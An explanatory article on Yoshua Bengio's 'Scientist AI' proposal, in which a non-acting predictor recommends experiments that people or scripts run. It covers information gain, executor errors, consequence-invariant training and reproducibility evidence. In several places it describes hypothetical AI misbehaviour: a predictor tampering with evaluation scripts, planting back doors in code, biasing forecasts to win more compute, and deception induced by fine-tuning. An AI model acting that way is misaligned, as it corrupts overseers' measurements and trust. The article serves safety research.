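# Experiments specified by a predictive AI and carried out by people or simple tools

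## Who does what when an AI recommends experiments and others run them

In some proposals for using advanced AI safely in research, an AI system that only answers questions recommends an experiment, and people, or simple software under their control, carry it out. Supporters hope to benefit from a very capable AI's knowledge without giving it the means to act on the world. The best-known version is the "Scientist AI" of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a system that picks out informative experiments, which humans then "perform or simulate".

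A predictor here is an AI that answers questions with probabilities and takes no actions itself. An experiment specification is the written or machine-readable description of what to run, measure and analyse. The executor is the person, script or system that carries out the specification, and specification fidelity is how closely what the executor ran matches the specification. Fidelity does not measure the quality of the experiment, since an executor can follow a bad specification perfectly.

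Nobody has yet shown a trustworthy predictor working in this role. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the mathematics of the design, but they give only a list of requirements for its data-processing stage, not a finished algorithm. In July 2026 LawZero (2026), the organisation building the Scientist AI, announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. In most published cases of AI-recommended experiments, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) recommends the experiments. Those cases are evidence about whether people and scripts run what someone else specified and how their mistakes affect the result, but not about whether a predictor's recommendations would deserve trust.

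### A small alignment experiment

Suppose a safety team wants to know whether teaching a language model falsehoods about one subject makes it deceive people about others. The predictor recommends fine-tuning (further training) two copies of a small model, one on correct answers to medical questions and the other on wrong answers to the same questions. The team then compares how often each copy deceives people.

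Researchers have run similar experiments without a predictor. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned several openly available models on normal and faulty data in medicine, mathematics and coding. On DeceptionBench, a set of 180 test cases, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceived in 22.16 per cent of cases after fine-tuning on normal medical data and in 34.46 per cent after fine-tuning on severely wrong medical data. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 17.78 and 22.78 per cent.

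The work falls into six steps, and different parties could take each one.

| Step | In the example | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Propose the comparison and give probabilities for its outcomes | The predictor; in published cases usually a language model |
| Specify | Fix the model, data, training settings, test questions and scoring rule | A researcher, perhaps working from a draft by the AI |
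| Approve | Decide whether the experiment is safe and worth the computing time | A research lead or safety reviewer, with an automated harm check |
| Run | Train both copies and collect their answers | An engineer or a script |
| Analyse | Score the answers and compare the two rates | A researcher, an analysis script, or a language model acting as judge |
| Report | Record the result and return it to the predictor's data | A researcher or an automatic log |

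### Recommending and specifying

In the Scientist AI proposal a good recommendation is one with high information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about competing theories from seeing the experiment's outcome. Invented numbers show how it works. Let the "spread" theory hold that false medical training leads to general deception, let the "no-spread" theory deny it, and give each a probability of one half. Suppose a clear rise in deception would appear with probability 0.9 under the spread theory and, through chance, with probability 0.2 under the other. The overall probability of a rise is then 0.55. Write H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) for the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The information gain is

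H(0.55) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.2)] ≈ 0.993 − 0.595 ≈ 0.40 bits,

where a full bit would settle the question. The 0.9 and the 0.2 come from the predictor. If they are badly off, the team spends its computing time on an experiment that teaches it little, and nothing in the later steps will reveal that a better one was available.

"Fine-tune on two datasets and compare deception" is also underspecified because it omits choices that can change the result. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) shows what a full specification contains. For training, it lists the size and scaling of the adapters (small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed), one pass over 4,100 examples, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ with five warm-up steps, weight decay, a cap on gradient size and a random seed of 42. For testing, it specifies four answers per model to each of 240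 broad prompts, with every answer judged once for alignment and once for coherence. The training table of Hu and colleagues is nearly as detailed but lists no seed, so another team working from it would have to pick one.

The word "deceives" is the hardest item to define. Hu and colleagues use two definitions. On a benchmark called MASK, a model is dishonest if it contradicts under pressure what it says when asked neutrally. On DeceptionBench, it is deceptive if its written reasoning agrees with its belief and its final answer does not. The choice of measure matters even within one benchmark. After the Qwen model was trained on severely wrong medical data, its honesty score fell from 74.45 to 32.48 on the part of MASK where it has to provide facts, but rose from 85.60 to 98.40 on the part about disinformation. A team that specified only the disinformation part would have reported that wrong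 medical data makes this model more honest. MASK's labels can also be disputed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports low agreement between those labels and a language model that read the whole transcript, partly because MASK checks a single proposition and models often lie about something else.

A specification can be complete and still confound two causes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on risky and on safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the model was then harder to corrupt again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched the lengths, most of the effect disappeared and the restored model could be corrupted again. Even a careful executor would not have caught this, because the flaw was in the files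 the specification named.

Matched controls are the usual defence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) pair twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets with benign versions that have the same prompts but well-behaved answers, and they train on both with the same configuration and seed. They use only one seed per dataset, so it is unclear how much a different seed would change the rates.

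### Approval

The approver decides whether the experiment should happen. The example carries a modest risk, because if the spread theory is right, the team will have made a model that deceives, and somebody will have to decide who may use it and when to delete it. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to help by acting as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that an output or action will cause harm and blocks it if that probability exceeds a threshold. A guardrail with poor estimates will let through things it should stop, as will a tired human reviewer.

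A less obvious weakness is that approval covers only what is in the specification. If an executor fills in a missing detail, or changes one to get the job to run, the resulting experiment is one that nobody approved. Low fidelity to the specification is therefore a safety problem as well as a scientific one.

### Running

An engineer could start both training jobs by hand, but more often a scripted pipeline would do it. A scripted pipeline is software that runs fixed steps and does not learn or choose its own next task, so it would train the two copies named in its configuration file and stop. A scaffold, by contrast, is ordinary code that calls a model, passes the model's outputs on and determines what happens next. It might send the results to a language model, receive a proposal for a third dataset and start that job too. If no person decides anything in between, the arrangement is a closed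 loop, which raises the question of whether the whole has become an agent even though the script contains no intelligence.

The most likely mistakes at this step are simple ones, such as a wrong file path, an old version of the data or a setting that silently keeps its default, but they can have a large effect on the conclusion. If, in the earlier example with invented numbers, the executor accidentally trains both copies on the same file one time in five, the probability of a rise under the spread theory falls from 0.9 to 0.76, and the information gain falls from 0.40 to 0.24 bits. After seeing no rise, a reader who assumes faultless execution cuts the probability of the spread theory from 50 to 11 per cent, but a reader who allows for the mix-up should cut it only to 23 per cent.

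Partial mix-ups can matter too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of misaligned samples in an otherwise clean training set is enough to induce substantial dishonesty. Hu and colleagues found that the effect varied by model. When they put wrong medical answers into an ordinary instruction dataset at a ratio of 2 per cent, the Qwen model's deception rate rose from 18.89 to 22.78 per cent, which was most of the increase that a wholly wrong dataset had caused. The Llama model showed no clear rise until the ratio reached about 30 per cent. A few stray files in the "correct" dataset could therefore hide the effect in one model and do nothing noticeable in another, and the executor cannot know beforehand which case applies.

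### Analysing and reporting

Someone must now turn several hundred answers into two percentages. Hu and colleagues followed the published benchmarks closely but still had to depart from them. They replaced MASK's original judge model with a cheaper one, reworded the DeceptionBench prompt slightly so that their models would answer in the required format, and dropped the answers that did not comply, typically fewer than 10 of the 180. These decisions were reasonable and openly stated, but an original specification would not have contained them, and their effect is not negligible when the differences being measured are so small. The Qwen model's two medical figures correspond to 32 and 41 deceptive answers out of 180, a gap of nine answers, or five percentage points. The standard error for the difference is roughly four points, so this gap could easily be chance. The Llama model's gap of twelve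 points is harder to dismiss as chance.

Mistakes can enter as late as the write-up. The text of *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* describes the Llama result as an increase in deception of nearly 35 per cent, but a rise from 22.16 to 34.46 is about 55 per cent. The error probably came from dividing by the larger figure, which gives about 36 per cent. A human reader can check the table, but a predictor given only the sentence in the text would learn the wrong effect size.

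For this reason, the form of the report matters in the Scientist AI design. Bengio and colleagues (2026) want the training data to separate direct measurements and executed computations from communication acts, which are records that somebody claimed something. A log of all 180 answers and scores would belong with the measurements, while an engineer's summary would be entered as a claim that could be believed or doubted. This separation guards against exaggeration and arithmetic errors, but it doesn't help when a run used the wrong file, because the genuine log of that run is an accurate record of a different experiment.

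### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Reproducibility, in the broad sense, is whether the same specification gives the same result when run again, by the same executor or another. *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery's guide for peer reviewers, distinguishes repeatability (researchers can reliably repeat their own computation), reproducibility (an independent group gets the same result using the original researchers' materials), and replicability (an independent group gets the same result using materials it developed entirely on its own).

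In the example, the engineer repeats the run by launching the script again. A second laboratory reproduces the result by downloading the script and both datasets. A third replicates the finding by writing its own training code and perhaps collecting its own medical questions. These checks catch different faults. Running the script again with new seeds shows how much of the gap is due to chance, but it cannot expose a mislabelled data file, because every run uses the same file. The second laboratory has the same problem, since it downloads that file. Writing everything afresh gives the best chance of finding the error but takes the most work. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls re-implementation from scratch labour-intensive. It also cites a replication of reinforcement learning results in which the seed and the scale of the rewards significantly changed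 the apparent size of the reported improvements.

The terms "reproducibility" and "replication" don't have settled meanings. ACM swapped its definitions of the two in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so older papers may use them the other way round. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) counts re-implementing the same experiment as a form of reproducibility, and keeps "conceptual replicability" for testing the same hypothesis by a fundamentally new approach.

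### Why keep execution out of the AI's hands

The case for this division of work rests on an account of what makes an AI system an agent. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues name three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system and its freedom to choose among them. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal; a chess program has it because it favours winning over losing. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. They restrict two in case one restriction fails. LawZero describes the aim as limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

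Running experiments gives an AI more ways to act. An AI with permission to launch training jobs can write files, use computing time and create new models, whereas a predictor can only return a number. If the AI had hidden aims, it could use these abilities to pursue them. Bengio and colleagues warn that an untrusted agent helping with safety research might propose code containing back doors that people cannot detect. They also worry about an AI tampering with the sources of its own information gain. A system that both chooses the experiment and operates the measuring equipment could interfere with the measurement to make results look informative. If somebody else ran the experiment, the system would have to get the interference past them.

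Dividing the work this way protects only partly, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The AI's answers influence the people who read them, and a team that carries out every recommendation without thinking gives the AI much of the freedom to act that the team meant to withhold. How well the division protects therefore depends on whether people examine the experiments before approving and running them.

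That examination takes time, and the work grows quickly. Domingues and colleagues studied eight models and thirteen datasets, which makes 104 fine-tuning runs, not counting the benign controls. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items, with ten answers to each free-form prompt and two judge models scoring every answer. This is too much to do by hand, so in practice the executor for a study of this size is a scripted pipeline with a few people watching it. Those people must either approve runs one at a time, which delays every round, or approve the whole grid at once, which means a single wrong line in the configuration file can affect all 104 runs.

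## The Scientist AI proposal: the model suggests, people run

Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe scientific discovery as a cycle. Researchers start with data, form competing theories to explain it, and design an experiment whose outcome would favour some of those theories over others. They then add the outcome to the data and repeat the process. Under the proposal, the Scientist AI assigns probabilities to theories given the data so far, and a separate component uses those probabilities to suggest informative experiments. People perform or simulate the experiments and collect the new data. In AI safety research, performing and simulating a training job or evaluation are nearly the same, because the experiment already runs on a computer.

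A neural network called the experiment generator suggests the experiments. Nobody could list and score every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train the generator as a GFlowNet (generative flow network), which learns to produce high-scoring candidates more often than low-scoring ones. The score is information gain. If frequency were strictly proportional to the score, an experiment worth 0.40 bits would come up four times as often as one worth 0.10 bits, and the people reading the suggestions would see a varied list instead of only the top-scoring experiment. The Scientist AI would also act as a guardrail on the generator, to block dangerous or unethical suggestions. Bengio and colleagues add that most investigations stay within one field, so a system limited to that field might be enough for now.

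### Scoring an experiment before anyone runs it

The information gain of an experiment e is the mutual information between the theories t and the possible outcomes y:

I(T; Y | e) = Σₜ Σᵧ p(t) p(y | t, e) log₂ [ p(y | t, e) / p(y | e) ],

where p(t) is the current probability of a theory and p(y | e) = Σₜ p(t) p(y | t, e) is the overall probability of an outcome. The ratio compares the probability that one theory gave to the outcome with the probability that all the theories gave it together. The result is the same number of bits as the calculation with H(p) gave for the medical fine-tuning example.

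Working through every theory and outcome for every candidate would cost too much. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose another network, the information gain estimator, which takes an experiment specification and returns an estimate of the gain. It learns from synthetic examples, and producing one takes three steps:

1. Draw a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the generator.
2. Draw a theory relevant to that experiment from the Scientist AI's distribution over theories.
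3. Draw an outcome from the Scientist AI, on the assumption that the theory is correct and that somebody performs the experiment.

The estimator then has to predict the logarithm of the ratio. In the medical example, the two theories are equally likely, and the probability of a rise in deception is 0.9 under the spread theory and 0.2 under the no-spread theory. There are four possible draws. The spread theory with a rise occurs 45 per cent of the time and gives log₂(0.9/0.55) = 0.71. The spread theory without a rise gives −2.17 (5 per cent of draws), the no-spread theory with a rise gives −1.46 (10 per cent), and the no-spread theory without a rise gives 0.83 (40 per cent). Some values are negative because an outcome can point towards the wrong theory. The weighted average is 0.40 bits, and an estimator that minimises its squared error learns that average. The method is cheap because it requires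 no real experiments, but any mistake in the Scientist AI's probabilities directly affects the score.

The score also depends on those probabilities being consistent with each other. The overall chance of a rise has to equal the weighted average of its chances under the two theories. The Scientist AI's training would penalise such inconsistencies, but the language models used as the predictor in most published cases have had no such training. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven of them are consistent anyway. Each model read a short set of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and answered separate questions about the probability of an event, the probability of each hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from the figures implied by its other answers,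 and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, and remained so when the questions were reworded.

On average, a mismatch like this can only make an experiment look more informative than it is, although the effect may be slight. If a model put the overall chance of a rise at 0.62 instead of 0.55, the estimate would go from 0.40 to 0.41 bits. Inaccurate answers can distort the estimate more. The consistency check helps there too, because in all seven models, answers with larger mismatches tended to be further from the truth. A team could therefore treat a mismatch as a warning even when it has no correct answer to compare with.

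### When some runs are faulty

The estimator assumes that the executor follows the specification, because it imagines each outcome as the result of somebody performing the experiment. The following numbers, invented for illustration, show how this assumption can distort the estimate. The two theories are still equally likely and still predict a rise with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, but 30 per cent of runs now go wrong, and a faulty run shows a rise half the time under either theory. The probability of a rise is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 under the spread theory and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29 under the no-spread theory.

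| | All runs faithful | 30 per cent of runs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rise under the spread theory | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Chance of a rise under the no-spread theory | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Information gain | 0.40 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Belief in the spread theory after a rise | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Belief in the spread theory after no rise | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Faults in 30 per cent of runs destroy more than half of the information, partly because the team does not know which runs went wrong. If it could identify and discard the faulty runs, it would keep 70 per cent of the original 0.40 bits per run, or 0.28. In this example, a log that exposed every fault would therefore save about 0.10 bits per run.

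After a rise, belief in the spread theory should be 0.73, but a predictor unaware of the errors gives 0.82. Repeating the experiment may not correct this. After three rises in a row, the unaware predictor gives 0.99. If each run had an independent chance of a fault, the right figure would be 0.95. If there was instead a 30 per cent chance that one bug in the script had determined the result of all three runs, it would be 0.81, slightly less than a single faithful run would justify.

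Errors can also distort the choice of experiment. A simpler experiment that nobody gets wrong might have a positive result with probability 0.8 under one theory and 0.25 under the other, which yields 0.23 bits. An estimator that assumes faithful execution would still score the medical experiment higher, at 0.40 bits, although faulty runs reduce its actual yield to 0.18. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but their method could be adapted to address it. The Scientist AI could draw outcomes on the assumption that a particular team has received the specification, rather than that the experiment takes place as written. The team's error rate would then lower the score of experiments that are easy to get wrong. The system would need data on how often executors fail, and at what.

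### Why results wait for the next training run

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues rule out improving the AI's recommendations by rewarding it when an experiment turns out to be informative. Such rewards would favour anything that made results look informative, including specifications that influence the person or tool running the experiment and measures that are easy to shift. They propose consequence-invariant training instead, which forbids rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a predictor because of what its answers bring about in the world. The rule covers predicted consequences as well as real ones. It also applies to choosing between saved copies of the model, so a developer could not keep the copy whose recommendations had worked best in the laboratory.

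The reason, according to the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), is that an AI that learned to reduce its prediction errors after deployment would have an incentive to bias its predictions so that engineers would give it more computing power.

The predictor therefore trains on a fixed dataset. It then recommends an experiment, and people run it and record the outcome. That record may become part of a larger dataset for a later training run, but the predictor that made the recommendation never receives a score for it. Training can still include questions about the future, since an AI must be able to forecast an experiment's outcome to be useful for choosing one. The training process compares the forecast with the probability that the existing data support, not with what happens afterwards.

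The formal version is a symmetry condition. Take any relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and swaps only futures that the AI's starting assumptions (its prior) make equally probable. Training is consequence-invariant if

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where Qₜ is the predictor after step t and ν gives the probability of moving from one predictor to the next. If training favoured one future over an equally probable alternative, swapping the two would change these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues ask for the symmetry in the training process and not in every predictor along the way, because ordinary errors will almost certainly make a half-trained predictor lopsided.

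Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence invariance with a counter that moves one place left or right at each step. The published prediction itself influences the probability of a move to the right, which can range from one quarter to three quarters. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images, so if it pushes the counter right at +3, it must push equally hard to the left at −3. It therefore cannot steer the counter to +5, which would require a push to the right from both places. It could steer the counter to 0, because pushing left from +3 and right from −3 is symmetrical. The protection this condition gives thus depends on the symmetries of the situation, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to test by observing a system's behaviour from outside.

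If new results reach the predictor only through retraining, a laboratory that finishes ten experiments a week would have to retrain constantly or choose most of its experiments with a predictor that has not seen the latest results. It could instead include the new results in its next question to the predictor, but the 2025 paper describes feeding outputs and observations back like this as a way to turn the system into an agent.

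One participant in the forum discussion *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that without trial-and-error interaction with its environment, such a system is merely a "knowledge indexing AI". Bengio would accept part of this, since his talk compares the system to "a theoretical scientist not an experimental scientist" and leaves the planning of experiments for later. The research cycle answers part of the objection, because experiments run by people supply data about the effects of intervening in the world. However, the AI receives that data in batches, and only for the experiments that people chose to run.

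### A fact or an executor's report

The damage from a faulty run depends on whether the later dataset records its result as a fact or as a communication act (somebody's claim). Bengio treats even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. The AI has to consider the truth of such a claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it, alongside others such as a mistake.

Suppose a faulty run of the medical experiment showed a rise. If the dataset records as fact that wrong medical training raised deception, the AI gives the spread theory a probability of 0.82. If the dataset instead records that the engineer reported a rise, and the AI accounts for the 30 per cent of runs that are faulty, the probability is 0.73. The gap is wider for a more decisive experiment. If the no-spread theory allowed a rise only one time in a thousand, the probability would be 0.999 with the supposed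 fact and 0.84 with the report. The generator searches for experiments on which the theories' predictions differ sharply, so it would tend to pick the ones where a false fact does the most harm.

More computing power would not fix the error. The mathematics in the 2026 paper assumes that every recorded observation is true, and training moves the predictor towards the probabilities that follow from those records. If a record is false, those probabilities are wrong, and better training brings the predictor closer to them.

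A report, however, leaves open the possibility that the run was faulty. Suppose earlier evidence had put the probability of the spread theory at 0.99, and the engineer then reported no rise. The AI would lower that probability only to 0.97, and would raise the probability of a faulty run from 0.30 to 0.67. This is reasonable if executors often fail, but it also means that a genuine surprise would have to be repeated several times before the theory's probability changed much.

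Training jobs are an awkward case because the output of a computation counts as a fact even when the job loaded the wrong file. A safer record would list the code and files used and the resulting number, and the predictor would then estimate whether the run matched the specification. Bengio and colleagues do not define their data processing in this much detail. They accept that it may introduce rare errors, including mis-specified observations, though an error rate of 30 per cent would not count as rare. They recommend data-quality checks and more caution where safety is at stake.

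If results enter as reports, the AI also has to estimate how reliable the people reporting them are. Some of Potash's questions resemble this task, since they give the model claims from several sources and require it to infer from track records which sources are careful. On the simpler questions that stated every probability, all seven models were nearly consistent. When the descriptions were verbal and the claim had several linked parts, Claude Haiku 5.5's average mismatch was large enough to change a probability of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. DeepSeek V4-Pro, however, had persistent inconsistencies even on questions that stated every probability. These were language models reading invented records, so the result does not carry over to a trained Scientist AI. It does suggest that a team using a language model in this role should give it executors' error rates as numbers instead of describing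 an engineer as "usually reliable", and should still check that its answers are consistent.

### People who act on predictions

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that the AI would be a dangerous influence on the people who read its answers if it had goals of its own. Even an AI whose only goal was long-run predictive accuracy could improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. An honest predictor raises a subtler problem, performative prediction, in which publishing a forecast changes the probability of the event.

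This can happen in many ways in experiments. Suppose a training job has an even chance of showing a rise. An engineer who sees no rise, but knows that the AI expected one, may suspect a bug and run the job again. Suppose also that the probability of a second run equals the AI's forecast q, and that the engineer reports only the last result. The chance of a reported rise is then 0.5 + 0.5 × q × 0.5, which equals q when q is two thirds. Two thirds is therefore the correct forecast of whether the engineer will report a rise, although each run shows one only half the time.

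Sometimes any of several forecasts would prove correct if the AI made it. Suppose a laboratory will fund a safety technique only if the AI expects it to succeed, and the technique needs that funding. Either a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent forecast of success could then prove correct, so whatever selects the forecast effectively decides whether the technique is funded.

The 2025 paper's reply is to ask what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence, perhaps because somebody deleted it at once. A second copy of the Scientist AI could then judge whether revealing the answer would do harm. In the rerun example, the answer to the counterfactual question is one half, the figure a researcher wants.

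In 2026, Bengio and colleagues take another approach and have the predictor model the effect of its own answer. They treat the release of a prediction as an intervention, written do(·), and ask for a value q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate of the probability of y in context x, and Q̃ is the answer that people actually see. In other words, the prediction should still be right once people have read it. Where several values satisfy the equation, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. Where none does, the scaffold can release the value that comes closest.

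This takes the choice away from the predictor, but somebody still has to write sensible criteria. Another, much simpler precaution for experiments is to hide the forecast from whoever runs them, as in a blinded clinical trial. A scripted pipeline that never reads the forecast has the same advantage.

A predictor with a hidden aim might also recommend experiments to shape the data that its successors learn from. Bengio and colleagues answer that the current training run uses a fixed dataset and so gives no reward for influencing later ones. This removes a direct incentive, but over several generations developers could still favor predictors whose experiments produced exciting results. They would then be selecting predictors for the effects of their recommendations.

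### Tampering with the source of information

Even an AI that operates no equipment could tamper with its sources of information through the experiments it specifies. For example, it could include an evaluation script that replaces the real scores with ones that clearly favor a single theory. To address this, the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues excludes such interference from the scope of the experiment and poses the question in a hypothetical world where the experiment cannot affect the AI's own computations. An AI that reasons within that world has no reason to propose plans that alter its code or surroundings.

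The exclusion works only if somebody can describe the forbidden interference well enough for the AI, or the person checking the script, to recognise it. Hypothetical questions also raise a mathematical problem, because a conditional probability is the probability that the condition and the outcome both hold, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition contradicts what the AI knows, this becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer would satisfy the training objective. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent could use this freedom to influence events, so they would have the guardrail reject questions with impossible premises, and those with very improbable premises when harm could result. Most experiments should pass, because a team could fine-tune two models for reasons of its own, and assuming the AI played no part in the decision doesn't contradict what it knows.

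### What the safety argument leaves out

The main theorem in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor to at most C × R at every training step. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among newly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Nobody can compute either number directly. The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated false assurances. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer it only to give a sense of scale, since real mistakes might well be connected.

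A dangerous experiment need not fit that pattern. It might result from one honest underestimate of a training job's risk, and the argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also does not cover deliberate misuse, a dataset or prior engineered to steer the predictor, attacks through the questions, interactions between several predictors, or the safety of agentic systems built around the predictor. It covers executors' errors only as the rare bad records already mentioned. The paper says its theorems do not settle the separate question of whether the data contain enough information for even a perfect reasoner to recognise a hazard.

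Experiments that are each approved separately can also add up to a large risk. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more, compared with staying silent. With a threshold of 0.7, an experiment that doubled the odds of harm would just pass, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. Ten such experiments in a row would multiply the odds by 1,024 and could turn a risk of one in 100,000 into about one in 100. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. Their safety case depends on a separate assumption that the total increase stays within bounds, and one option they mention is to spread a risk budget over a limited number of releases.

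### Studying superintelligence, and what exists so far

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested several uses for the Scientist AI, including research on AI safety. It would help people find out whether an assuredly safe superintelligent agent is possible, or whether some fundamental obstacle appears as computing power grows. If one is possible, people would then need to learn how to build it, whether the assurances would be firm or only probabilistic, and whether researchers could have strong assurance at each step. Bengio and colleagues would not give this work to an untrusted agent, because of the risk of hidden back doors. They argue that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend against a rogue one, since treaties and regulation reduce that danger without removing it.

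This research would be difficult because safe experiments may yield little information. Suppose that under one theory safety methods work at any level of capability, and under another they fail only in systems far more capable than today's. The two theories make nearly the same prediction for a small present-day model, perhaps good behaviour with probability 0.90 and 0.88. If the theories start out equally likely, the expected information gain from testing that model is less than a thousandth of a bit. More informative experiments would need more capable models, which are more dangerous to build. The Scientist AI might find a test on small models that separates the theories, or an argument that makes the experiment unnecessary, but a good method for choosing experiments cannot guarantee that a safe and informative one exists.

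LawZero's publications so far report no experiment that a Scientist AI recommended and people then ran. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and one empirical study. In that study, researchers masked or added noise to the internal activity of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They found that the models could easily identify which sentence the researchers had disturbed. LawZero presents this work as a study of language models, not as a product of the research cycle.

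The 2026 paper proposes tests that people could carry out without a finished system. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with a similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers could also fine-tune an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective and see whether its safety and reasoning improve.

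*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for that paper, says LawZero expects the Scientist AI to speed up research in AI safety and other fields by generating hypotheses. However, LawZero plans to start with a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems when it demonstrates its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026).

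## Rebuilding published experiments from their written descriptions

There are no Scientist AI experiments to examine, so evidence about written specifications comes mostly from published papers. A paper's methods section is a kind of experiment specification, and a stranger can test whether it is sufficient by rebuilding the experiment from the text alone. Human authors are an imperfect substitute for the predictor. A predictor's specifications could be better than theirs, because authors write mainly to communicate findings, often under a page limit, while a predictor could write only instructions, at any length. They could also be worse, because authors have already run their experiment and can look up what they did, while a predictor may recommend something nobody has tried.

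### Machine-learning papers without the code

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes Raff's attempts to implement the methods of 255 papers, dated from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code. Raff counted an attempt as a success if the new code confirmed at least three quarters of a paper's claims. Speed improvements could be somewhat smaller than reported, such as 300-fold instead of 700-fold. By that standard, 162 attempts (63.5 per cent) succeeded.

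Some of the 93 failures may have come from a false result or a bug in Raff's own code rather than an incomplete description. Raff rarely suspected false results, however, and recalls four main obstacles: ambiguous notation or language, missing steps, equations whose derivatives the reader had to work out, and unstated settings that seemed minor but greatly changed the outcome. This list comes from memory, because Raff did not record the cause of each failure at the time.

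Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten had a statistically significant relationship with successful reproduction. The strongest was readability, measured by how many times Raff had to read a paper before the implementation felt complete. Raff reproduced all 45 papers that needed only one reading. This measure is of little use for forecasting, because nobody knows how many readings a specification needs until they have tried to implement it.

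Other features can be seen before an attempt begins. Raff did better when the authors stated their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which researchers fix before training) and when a paper had more tables per page, perhaps because a table gives the reader exact numbers to aim for. More equations per page were associated with failure. Success was associated with either very detailed pseudo-code (an outline of an algorithm in code-like language) or none, while failure was associated with a terse list of steps that sent the reader elsewhere for details. Of the 57 papers with such a list, 29 took six or more readings, when about 17 would be expected if the list and the number of readings were unrelated. A predictor's recommendation could easily take the form of a short numbered list, but Raff's results suggest that full prose would serve the executor better.

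Large training jobs may be especially hard to specify. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, despite having access to one, and suspects that either the software was immature or the papers left out details of how the original cluster was organised. Among papers whose code Raff did not look at, those whose authors had released it were not significantly easier to reproduce, so a public repository is no sign that the written description is complete.

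A reply from a paper's authors predicted successful reproduction better than any other single feature. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Raff also reproduced 68 per cent of the 205 papers whose authors were not contacted, compared with 46 per cent of the 50, which suggests that Raff wrote mostly about the hard ones. The replies may not account for the whole difference, because authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff points out that an answer may have encouraged the person doing the work. Still, a gap between 85 and 4 per cent is hard to explain unless many of the papers lacked something that their authors could supply in an email.

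Raff made every attempt alone, and another reader would probably have got stuck on different papers. One success took four and a half years of intermittent work. Whether a text is sufficient therefore depends partly on who reads it and how long they persist.

### Cancer experiments

From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tested published methods by trying to repeat the experiments. The team wrote a full protocol for each experiment and had it peer reviewed before starting laboratory work. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers.

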